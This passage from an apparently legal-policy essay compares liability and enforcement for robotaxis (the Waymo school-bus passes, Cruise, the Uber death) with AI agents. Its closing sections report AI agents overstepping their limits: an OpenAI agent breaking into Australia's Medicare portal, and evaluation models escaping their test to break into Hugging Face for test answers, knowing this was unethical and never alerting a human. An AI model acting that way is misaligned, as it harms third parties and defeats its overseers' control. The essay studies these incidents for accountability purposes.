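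Product liability can also cover crashes that no human driver would have avoided. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across an unlit road. Marchant and Bazzi think a human driver would probably have hit her too, although the Tempe police concluded that the test operator could have stopped if she had been watching the road. The car's laser sensors reportedly detected Herzberg six seconds before the crash, and Uber had disabled the automatic braking. A claim that compares the car only with a careful human driver might fail if Marchant and Bazzi are right, but a claim about the disabled automatic braking would be strong either way. Koopman and Widen's decision to keep both kinds of claim available therefore matters for victims.

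### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best-known American verdict about driving automation involved a human driver. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her companion, Dillon Angulo.

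In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal crash, on claims about Autopilot's design and warnings. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others.

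Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to throw out the verdict, but she refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the appeal was still pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups filed a brief supporting the company. They object to the size of the punitive award and to what they see as a new duty to install features that aren't standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026).

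The jury could put two-thirds of the blame on McGee, the driver, but the maker of a driverless taxi would have to find someone else to share it. That makes the verdict a poor guide to how blame would be divided in driverless cases, but it is better evidence of what litigation costs. The claims for a death and a catastrophic injury were large enough to justify paying for experts and years of litigation, and Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement. The verdict still came more than six years after the crash. The cyclist with the $12,000 claim could not afford that process or wait that long.

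Two early cases over self-driving cars ended in settlements, so neither produced a ruling on what the injured person had to prove. Uber settled quickly with Herzberg's relatives. Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist, sued GM after colliding with a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt in San Francisco in December 2017, when the Bolt began a lane change and then moved back. The police report blamed only Nilsson, but GM still settled, on terms his lawyer said satisfied him. Marchant and Bazzi doubt that a lawyer would have taken the case if a person had been driving. They expect companies to face claims even over crashes that someone else caused, because plaintiffs can argue that a machine with better sensors should have got out of the way.

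### Europe changes who has to explain the software

The EU has tried to address the cost of proof within product liability law. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces one from 1985. It covers products that go on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, and older products stay under the old rules. Software counts as a product, including AI systems and online software, except for free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

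The directive's test resembles the consumer expectations test. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. The maker also stays liable for defects caused by its own updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

The larger change concerns evidence. If the cyclist presents enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the maker does not comply, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A taxi that runs a red light in clear weather looks like an obvious malfunction. The law requires much the same inference that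 Marchant and Bazzi expect American juries to draw.

Courts also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to establish this difficulty. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, unless a country has removed that defense.

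Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law, also by December 9, 2026. Until then, an individual generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, so a cyclist in a country that misses the deadline could be left with the old rules for a while. But in countries such as Germany and France, victims of road crashes can already claim from the vehicle's insurer without proving that the driver was careless. There the directive may matter most to the insurer, when it tries to recover its payout from the maker.

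### Paying first and arguing afterward

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, passed before the country had any automated cars, takes the insurer-first approach. When an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable for the injury. An injured cyclist has to show that the car caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove bad driving or a defect. The insurer can reduce the payment if the cyclist was partly to blame. A person hurt inside the car can also claim, whereas a driver who hit a tree could not claim for their own injuries under ordinary motor insurance.

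The insurer may then recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the injured person, such as the software's maker. Someone still has to establish whether there was a defect, but that task now falls to the insurer, which has money and many claims. Suppose that one fault caused 40 crashes like the cyclist's, and the same insurer paid out $480,000 across all of them. The $80,000 investigation would then be worth paying for, though it would not have been for one injured wrist.

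Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, favors this system and argues that product liability is useless for making driverless cars safer. It says that victims get paid quickly and that makers still pay for their defects through insurers' recoveries and premiums. The second claim is less certain. If insurers find it hard to recover the money, they may raise everyone's premiums instead, and the maker of worse software would then pay no more than the maker of better software. This matters less where one company both writes the software and runs the taxis, as Waymo does, because its premiums depend on its own crashes. The British scheme also has little or no track record yet.

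Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, law professors at Virginia and Stanford, would go further and replace lawsuits with a no-fault system like workers' compensation once automated vehicles dominate the roads. Rabin describes the plan in Stanford Law School's *Fully Autonomous Vehicles Hit the Streets*. He thinks judges and juries are poorly equipped to assess the technology, and he accepts that the plan is theoretical for now. Under workers' compensation, people are more certain to be paid but give up the right to sue for more. That trade would be good for the cyclist but bad for Angulo. A company's engineers would also lose the warning they get from a large verdict, though premiums would give them a weaker one.

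### An agent that loses a stranger's money

All of these routes assume injury to a person or damage to physical property. AI agents mostly cause other kinds of loss. Suppose the invoice agent, while logged in as the supplier's administrator, replaces the supplier's bank details with those of a company that has since gone bankrupt. A florist who buys from the supplier pays a $12,000 invoice into the wrong account and loses the money. The florist has no contract with the bookkeeper's firm or the agent's developer.

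Product liability probably doesn't help the florist, even if a court treats the agent as a product. American courts generally limit it to injury and property damage and leave purely financial losses to contract law, which gives the florist no claim against a stranger. The European directive also excludes purely financial losses. Its disclosure rules and presumptions make a defect easier to prove, but they don't make those losses recoverable.

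Negligence law protects people less than Widen and Koopman's argument might suggest, because American and English courts are reluctant, with some exceptions, to find a duty to protect strangers from purely financial harm. The florist might also have lost if a human clerk had carelessly typed in the wrong bank details. A legal fiction that treats an agent like a person applies the limits on people's duties as well as the duties themselves. The limit on financial claims rarely matters in road crashes, which usually cause physical harm.

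Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care with AI agents can't eliminate the risk to other people. A firm could choose a well-tested agent, limit its access, check its logs every day, and still cause the florist's loss. Under negligence, the firm would not have to pay, because it was not careless. Strict liability would solve this if legislators also extended it to financial loss. They would have to set some limit, because one bad set of bank details can cost a thousand florists money, and then their suppliers.

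Europe gives people better protection against data loss, though with some odd limits. The directive covers the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. If an agent clearing out a shared folder deletes a neighbor's family photographs, the neighbor can claim, but a wedding photographer who loses a client's pictures the same way can't claim under the directive. Only individuals can claim, so the supplier would get nothing under it for a wrecked customer database.

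The invoice agent copied records but didn't destroy any, and the directive doesn't treat a loss of privacy as damage in itself. The people in those records could instead claim compensation under data protection law from an organization that broke the rules. The organization would be liable unless it proved that it wasn't responsible for the damage. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that fear of misuse can count as damage. The easiest organization to sue might well be the supplier, whose administrator's password was in a public code repository.

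European officials proposed the AI Liability Directive for claims that product liability doesn't cover. It would have made fault and causation easier to prove when an AI system caused harm, for any kind of loss that national law recognized. The European Commission abandoned it in 2025, so the florist has to rely on existing national law.

An insurer could pay the florist first, as in the British road scheme, but that scheme works because every car must be insured and carry a license plate. Agents don't have to be insured or carry any similar identifier. An insurer would also need to know how often agents lose people's money. One flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims in the same week.

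Banks may be a better place to start, because the florist's money had to pass through two of them. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse individuals and very small businesses that fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost, and the victim doesn't have to sue anyone. But the rule covers deception, and the agent in this example made a mistake, so the florist would not be reimbursed under it.

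## What happens after a rule is broken: tickets, recalls, suspensions and prosecutions

Even if the cyclist recovers the whole $12,000, the taxi may run the same light the next evening. Lawsuits and insurance premiums push a company toward better software, but slowly. Public authorities can respond to the driving directly. Police can write a ticket, a safety agency can press the maker for a recall, a licensing body can suspend a permit, and a prosecutor can bring charges. People who see the system as a driver will favor tickets, while those who see it as a product will favor recalls. Authorities in Austin, Texas, used both on the same cars for the same acts, so the two can be compared there.

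### School buses in Austin

Texas drivers must stop and stay stopped when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor sorts the footage, the district's police decide which clips show an offense, and the registered owner gets a ticket in the mail. Waymo LLC is the registered owner of Waymo's cars, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, so it gets the ticket even though nobody was driving.

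On August 20, 2025, Waymo released driving software with a new method of predicting what other road users were about to do. Its cars already had features that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive past the extended stop arm to clear the road. Waymo gave this explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a manufacturer files with NHTSA for a recall.

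The earliest pass that Waymo traced to the fault, which its own monitoring found, happened on September 22, when a car slowed to five miles an hour and then kept going. The same month, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off, and video of it reached the news. NHTSA opened a defect investigation on October 17. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the problem as "traffic safety violations," so the agency was investigating breaches of a conduct rule as a possible product defect.

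Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that such passes were becoming more common. The company released a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and every affected car had it by November 17, eight weeks after the first known pass.

On November 20 a lawyer for the district wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed buses 19 times since the school year began. Five of those passes came after November 5, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. In one of them the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Waymo refused. (All 19 videos date from November 14 or earlier, before the update had reached the last car.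 The five late passes showed that Waymo had reassured the district too soon, but not yet that the finished correction had failed.)

In early December Waymo announced a recall of the software in 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new version. Waymo owned them all, so it had no customers to notify. It also said its cars now behaved better around school buses than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

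The district then lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test. Waymo cars passed school buses again on December 11, 13 and 19 and on January 12, and the district's count reached 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

The January pass differed from the autumn ones. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past the stop arms. Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop.

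Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on March 25 while children were boarding, and the NTSB added the incident to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The board has not yet determined a probable cause. It has no enforcement power, but companies typically adopt its recommendations, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

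On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall worked, and opening one is not a finding that it failed. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported finishing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That may mean the problem is mostly over, though the period includes a summer, when few school buses run. Nobody has reported a collision in any of the Austin passes.

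### The same offense with different causes

The district's police treat a pass in October and the pass on January 12 as the same offense, but the technical causes were different. In October the software wrongly sent the car forward. In January the car stopped and requested help, and a person gave it the wrong answer, which new prediction software could not have prevented. The recall covered the fault Waymo had found, but the district kept counting passes regardless of cause, and its count showed the public that the problem had continued after the recall.

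A $300 ticket, though, could never have made Waymo explain how its cars predict the movements of a bus. NHTSA can demand that explanation. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated December 3, asked Waymo for video of each incident, recordings of any remote assistance, the paths the software had planned and the reasons for its decisions. The penalty for not answering is up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of more than $139 million.

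Tickets do seem to deter human drivers. The district recorded between 10,000 and 12,000 illegal passes a year before the cameras, and now records a little over 7,000. An assistant chief of its police told FOX 7 Austin that about 98 percent of the people ticketed in the fall semester did not get a second ticket, whereas Waymo had 24. That comparison is too hard on Waymo, because most drivers who pass a bus once may not meet another for months, while a taxi fleet works the same streets all day. A fair comparison needs the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped bus, which NHTSA asked for in the same letter. The agency has kept the incident totals in the November filing confidential, so outsiders still can't check the claim that the cars do better than people.

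But the police officer has a point about learning. A person who misjudges the bus and gets a ticket has to pay it. A ticket changes how Waymo's cars drive only if somebody at the company reads it, finds the cause and changes the software, and by then the fault may have spread through the fleet.

### California's notices

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket, because state law required them to issue tickets for moving violations to a driver or operator. They wrote that their citation books had no box for "robot," according to Rapid City Post's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn*.

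California legislators had already passed AB 1777 to deal with this, and it took effect in July 2026. An officer who sees a driverless car commit a violation issues a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. A spokesman for the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the notice goes to the manufacturer because it is the one responsible for correcting the behavior (*New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*). Assemblymember Phil Ting, who wrote the bill, had described it differently, saying it would treat driverless cars "as if there was a real person behind the wheel" (Piedmont Exedra, *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law*, 2025).

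California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the procedure for noncompliance notices. The officer can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming and leaves it in the car with the registration papers. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the driving as a danger to others. A company that withholds a notice can lose its permit.

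AB 1777 sets no specific penalty for a notice. The DMV investigates and decides what the company must fix, and if the company can't fix it, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to The Washington Times (2026). Rules adopted in April let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or the weather it may operate in, instead of taking every car off the road (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must also report the miles their vehicles travel, so officials can calculate the number of notices per mile.

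The notices are five months old, too new to judge by their results. The most consequential action against a driverless fleet since they began came on November 11, when the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones and one tried to get past a police traffic break. The department called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The order covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026).

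Waymo had already recalled its software that year because its cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. NHTSA recorded that the company restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. Waymo later resumed freeway driving, and its cars entered closed construction zones again. The California DMV's order on its permit then led Waymo to pause freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including in other states. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

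### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

The DMV had used its most drastic power three years earlier. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, knocked her into the path of a robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software, which had misread the crash as a side collision, then pulled the car over toward the curb, dragging her underneath it for about twenty feet. She survived with severe injuries.

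Few human drivers would have avoided the first impact, so an argument about careful driving would have been about the twenty feet that the car then dragged the pedestrian. Cruise's staff met DMV officials the day after the crash. The officials later said that the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and that they learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, had trouble with the internet connection while playing it, and didn't point out the dragging.

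Twenty-two days after the crash, on October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing because the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented its safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later. In November, it recalled the software in 950 cars and its chief executive resigned.

The penalties for misleading people came later and were much smaller. Cruise paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates robotaxi services, and $1.5 million to NHTSA for leaving the dragging out of crash reports. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. The three payments total about $2.1 million. General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into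 Cruise, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, citing competition and the cost of expanding. A year without driverless cars on the road hurt Cruise far more than the fines did, though it would be too much to say that the suspension ended the business.

### Elaine Herzberg's death and the criminal law

Federal prosecutors charged Cruise over its report, not its car's driving. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the person in the driver's seat over the car's driving.

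Rafaela Vasquez was employed to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Police concluded that she had been streaming a television show on her phone, but her lawyers disputed this. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a corporation. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

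The NTSB had by then found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because of her phone, and that Uber had contributed through weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators. Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the company had cut the crew in each test car from two people to one. People at Uber made these decisions over months, and homicide law fits a driver much more easily than a manager who makes a bad staffing decision. The term "moral crumple zone," which Koopman uses but the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined, describes Vasquez's position well, even if she did neglect her job.

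If the same car had been empty, Arizona would have had nobody to charge except the company it had already declined to prosecute, or a manager whose recklessness it could prove. A human driver who kills someone through gross carelessness can go to prison, but a driverless fleet can kill in the same way without anyone risking prison. Defenders of regulation can argue that this is tolerable because a suspension takes effect sooner than a trial and protects more people. The Law Commissions thought much the same when they reserved criminal charges mainly for companies that deceive the regulator. That reasoning holds only where a regulator has a permit to suspend and is willing to suspend it. Nobody, including Herzberg's relatives, could compel Arizona to act against Uber, though the governor suspended the company's testing eight days after her death.

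It is easier to prosecute a company for lying about a crash than for how its automated car drove, because a false crash report has a date and an author, and someone decided what to leave out. Prosecuting the lies may also matter more, because investigators depend on the company for most of what they know about a crash. In Cruise's case, even the video of the car dragging a pedestrian came from Cruise's cameras.

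### Whether fines are just a cost of business

| Tool | Speed | Reach | Deterrence | Public blame | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket or notice | Days to weeks | One act | Almost none from the money | Small, unless the tickets add up | A dated count that the company doesn't control |
| Recall | Eight weeks from first known pass to last update for the school buses, with the filing later | Every car with the software | The cost of repair and some bad publicity | Mild, since makers can call it voluntary | The cause, mostly in the maker's own words |
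| Restriction or suspension | 22 days for Cruise | A whole fleet in one state, and further if the company follows suit | Strong, because the cars stop earning | Strong | The regulator's reasons, and whatever the company submits to get its permit back |
| Prosecution | 13 months for Cruise's report, over five years for Vasquez | One defendant | Strong for people, weak for a company facing a $500,000 fine | The strongest | Sworn testimony if there is a trial, and neither case had one |

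Critics of using tickets to punish companies say that a rich firm will simply pay. Waymo's parking record supports them. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) reports that the company's cars collected 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, for $957,008 in fines, or about $115 a ticket. Waymo received 589 tickets in all of 2024, and the number has grown with the fleet. If the district in Austin had ticketed all 24 passes at $300 each, the bill would have been $7,200.

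Defenders of tickets reply that the purpose of a ticket is to add to a record that can lead to a recall or a suspension, not to collect money. The school bus case partly supports this. NHTSA opened its investigation because of a news video, not Austin's tickets, but the dated record of later passes made it possible to check whether the recall had worked. Without the cameras, the public would have had little evidence for judging Waymo's statement that its update had improved matters.

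It took a long time, though. Cars were still passing school buses in December 2025, and NHTSA opened its recall query the following November. The school district had the videos, but it had no permit to withdraw and could not keep Waymo's cars off the road during school hours. NHTSA had power over the fleet but used it slowly. California's arrangement is better on paper because the department that receives the notices also issues the permits, and it has shown that it will restrict a fleet within weeks. Parking tickets go to the city, and after 8,309 of them the cars were still getting more than a hundred a week.

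## How far AI agents resemble self-driving cars

San Francisco could send Waymo 8,309 parking tickets because each car has a license plate that leads to one registered owner. Road law depends on many such facts, and most of them don't hold for AI agents. Interface, which based its five levels of agent on British vehicle law, acknowledges that cars have physical bodies and a narrower scope than agents. Cars and agents differ in other ways too, and these differences weaken some of the four views more than others.

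### What a robotaxi has and an agent lacks

A robotaxi only drives, so NHTSA can plan to test it skill by skill. Nobody could list the skills needed by an agent that books flights and also corrects a payroll. Interface describes a system as more of an agent when it works from loosely stated goals, takes complex actions, and changes its approach as circumstances change. A tester would want to hold the goals, actions and approach fixed. Open-ended work is therefore the biggest problem for the product view, which relies on defining good behavior before the system is put to use.

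A self-driving taxi in California drives in an area that its company has mapped. The state can keep it off the freeways or out of bad weather, and if it breaks a law, it does so on a Californian street. An agent with a web browser can reach a server in any country. This is mainly a problem for licensing, because a license binds only where a government can enforce it. Australia could license every agent that its citizens use and still have little control over one that an American company runs for its own research.

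Traffic law is short enough for teenagers to learn for a driving test, but an agent doing ordinary office work can run into contract, privacy, copyright, tax and hacking law on the same day, sometimes in several countries' versions. This is another problem for the product view, because regulators would have to turn each body of law into tests. The actor view handles it better, since a duty to obey the laws that bind people already covers all of them. But many of the laws an agent could break depend on the actor's state of mind, which traffic offenses seldom do, so a court that treats the agent as the actor has to decide whether the software had the required knowledge or intent.

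Unlike self-driving cars, AI agents have no license plates, which makes it harder to find a wrongdoer afterward. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company detected the intrusion and ended it on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's models, according to KQED. This difficulty weakens the actor view, which requires identifying one agent among what may be many copies, and the user view, which requires finding the firm that started the agent. Harm from agents can also be harder to notice than a car crash. Interface points out that some of it is immaterial, or shows up only over time and at scale, and in those cases there may be nobody to complain.

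A carmaker knows its suppliers before the car leaves the factory, but an AI agent can add new ones in the middle of a job by passing work to another company's agent or to a person. Interface warns that this can greatly increase the number of parties with some connection to a harm. That weakens both the product and licensing views, because each needs one company that can answer for the whole system.

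Users have more control over AI agents than passengers have over self-driving cars. A robotaxi's passenger chooses a destination and little else. A robber could use the taxi as a getaway car but couldn't order it to ram a police cruiser. An agent's user can ask for a break-in outright, or can ask for a result so loosely that a break-in is one way to get it. Interface asks whether, in the second case, the user should have written a better instruction or the developer should have built an agent that handles vague ones. British law could excuse the person in the car with little risk because passengers don't give instructions about red lights. The same immunity for users of agents would protect people who use them to commit crimes. This difference favors the user view, and it weakens any rule that always holds the maker liable, including the computer driver approach.

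### Agents with one regulated job

Most of these gaps narrow when a firm gives an agent a single job in an industry that already has a regulator. Suppose a bank runs an agent that only pays invoices its business customers have approved. The task is nearly as fixed as driving. The agent works inside the bank's payment system, under payment and anti-money-laundering rules that the bank's staff already follow. Each payment carries the account numbers of both sides, which identify them much as a license plate identifies a car. The bank answers to its regulator regardless of which software it bought, and the customer chooses only whom to pay and how much.

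The British vehicle scheme would work for this agent with few changes. An examiner could set up several hundred thousand test invoices, some of them forged, and count the mistakes. The regulator could authorize the agent for payments under $5,000, raise the limit after a good year, and suspend the authorization if errors rose. The scheme would also suit an agent that renews routine prescriptions for a pharmacy chain, for the same reasons. The bookkeeper's invoice agent's job sounds just as narrow, but that agent could browse the open web and try whatever it found there, so an examiner who tested it only on invoices would learn little.

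The limits therefore have to be technical. An instruction to stick to invoices confines an agent only while the agent follows it, and a technical barrier is software that a capable agent may get around. A self-driving taxi, by contrast, is still a vehicle on a street even when its software is faulty. In two incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents went well beyond the job the company had given them.

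### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agency Services Australia publishes statistics about it through a web portal. In June an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was asked to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

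In November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach after a senator asked for them. All but the last of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which follows those documents.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
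| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff first see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute have heard | 92 |
| By September 24 | The prime minister has spoken about it in public | 97 |

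OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of past runs. It waited at least 29 days to tell Services Australia, then emailed an address where the public reports security problems, at 2:42 a.m. Australian time. The Australian government was also slow, but by days rather than months. Its staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

In its email, OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of the server's internal files and settings and had created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, or had deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave a similar account, describing the portal's contents as non-sensitive statistics, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*. He also raised the breach in a speech at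 the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reported that the incident may have compromised three other government systems. OpenAI apologized and promised an Australian task force to prevent more attacks, according to AAP's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

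### Hugging Face

The second incident happened during a test of how well unreleased OpenAI models could hack. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company. The models got out onto the internet, reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test, and broke in to get them, using stolen credentials among other means.

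Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion in mid-July without OpenAI's help. On July 21, OpenAI said its models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report and the evaluation group METR published an independent one.

The details that matter most for liability come from a lawsuit that draws on both reports, described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). According to the suit, about 700 agents took part, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting risky hacking. OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on July 5 and restarted the tests on July 7, and the agents entered Hugging Face's systems on July 10 and 11. If that is right, somebody at OpenAI had a warning sign days before the break-in. Nothing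 in the tabled documents suggests a similar warning before the Medicare breach, where the agent's assignment was ordinary research.

*When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, had escaped from tests and breached other organizations.

### Hacking laws and the missing intent

American prosecutors have long experience with people who break into company networks, but Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Victims can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, but they too must show that the access was intentional. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that no prosecutor had brought criminal charges over either incident by October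 13.

Australian law has the same gap. Under the federal Criminal Code, accessing restricted data is an offense only if the person intended the access and knew it was unauthorized. Nothing in the documents suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agent was doing on June 19, so a case against any individual would probably fail.

A case against the company would be a little easier. The Australian code has an unusually broad rule that lets a court find a company at fault because its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated an offense. But an employee, agent or officer of the company, acting within "his or her" authority, must still commit the forbidden act. "Agent" here means a human representative, and a judge would have to read the word very broadly to cover software.

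A prosecutor or plaintiff can try to get past the intent requirement by attributing intent to the software, arguing that people at the company knew enough, or looking for a law that doesn't require intent. Since July, lawyers and legislators have tried versions of all three.

### The Medicare breach under the four views

| View | Who had the duty | Was it breached? | What someone would have to prove | Remedy |
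| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The system is an actor | The agent | Yes, if a person doing the same would have been hacking | What the agent was trying to do | Payment by OpenAI, or retraining |
| The system is a product | OpenAI, as maker | Unclear, because the agent wasn't for sale | A defect, or a business practice that endangers the public | An order to change how it builds and tests |
| A licensed company is responsible | OpenAI, if it had needed a license | Yes | That its agent got in without permission | A fine, or suspension of the license |
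| The user keeps the duties | OpenAI, as the firm that set the task | Arguably | Knowledge for a hacking claim, carelessness for negligence | Compensation for the clean-up, or an injunction |

OpenAI appears in every row because it built the agent, ran it and gave it the job. The same was true at Hugging Face. These incidents therefore can't show who should be held responsible when a developer, a bookkeeping service and a bookkeeper's firm all contributed to a break-in. They are better evidence on the other columns, because the views require very different proof and lead to different remedies even when only one company could be responsible.

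**The agent as actor.** A human research assistant who failed to get files from one agency and then broke into another's would have done something wrong, and this view treats the June breach the same way. There may also be good evidence of intent. In the Hugging Face case, the lawsuit cites METR's finding that the reasoning of some agents showed they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". Another agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking", and none tried to alert a human. Prosecutors rarely have such clear statements from a human defendant. On O'Keefe and colleagues' functional account of intent, this evidence would be enough to establish it.

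An American court has since made that argument harder to use. In a ruling that Techdirt covered on August 5, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated a person, not an agentic tool, as the one who accesses a computer under the federal hacking law. Techdirt notes that it is hard to work out which person that is. A legislature could still give agents duties of their own, but a prosecutor in California can't impose them by reading the existing statute broadly.

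Punishing the agent would have achieved nothing in either case. The Medicare agent's job had ended before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach, and a court that wanted to punish the Hugging Face agents would first have to decide how to count 700 of them. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a version of this view that would have helped, in which developers must build agents to refuse illegal acts. That requirement would have to cover agents that a company runs internally, because the June agent lacked safeguards that the public models had.

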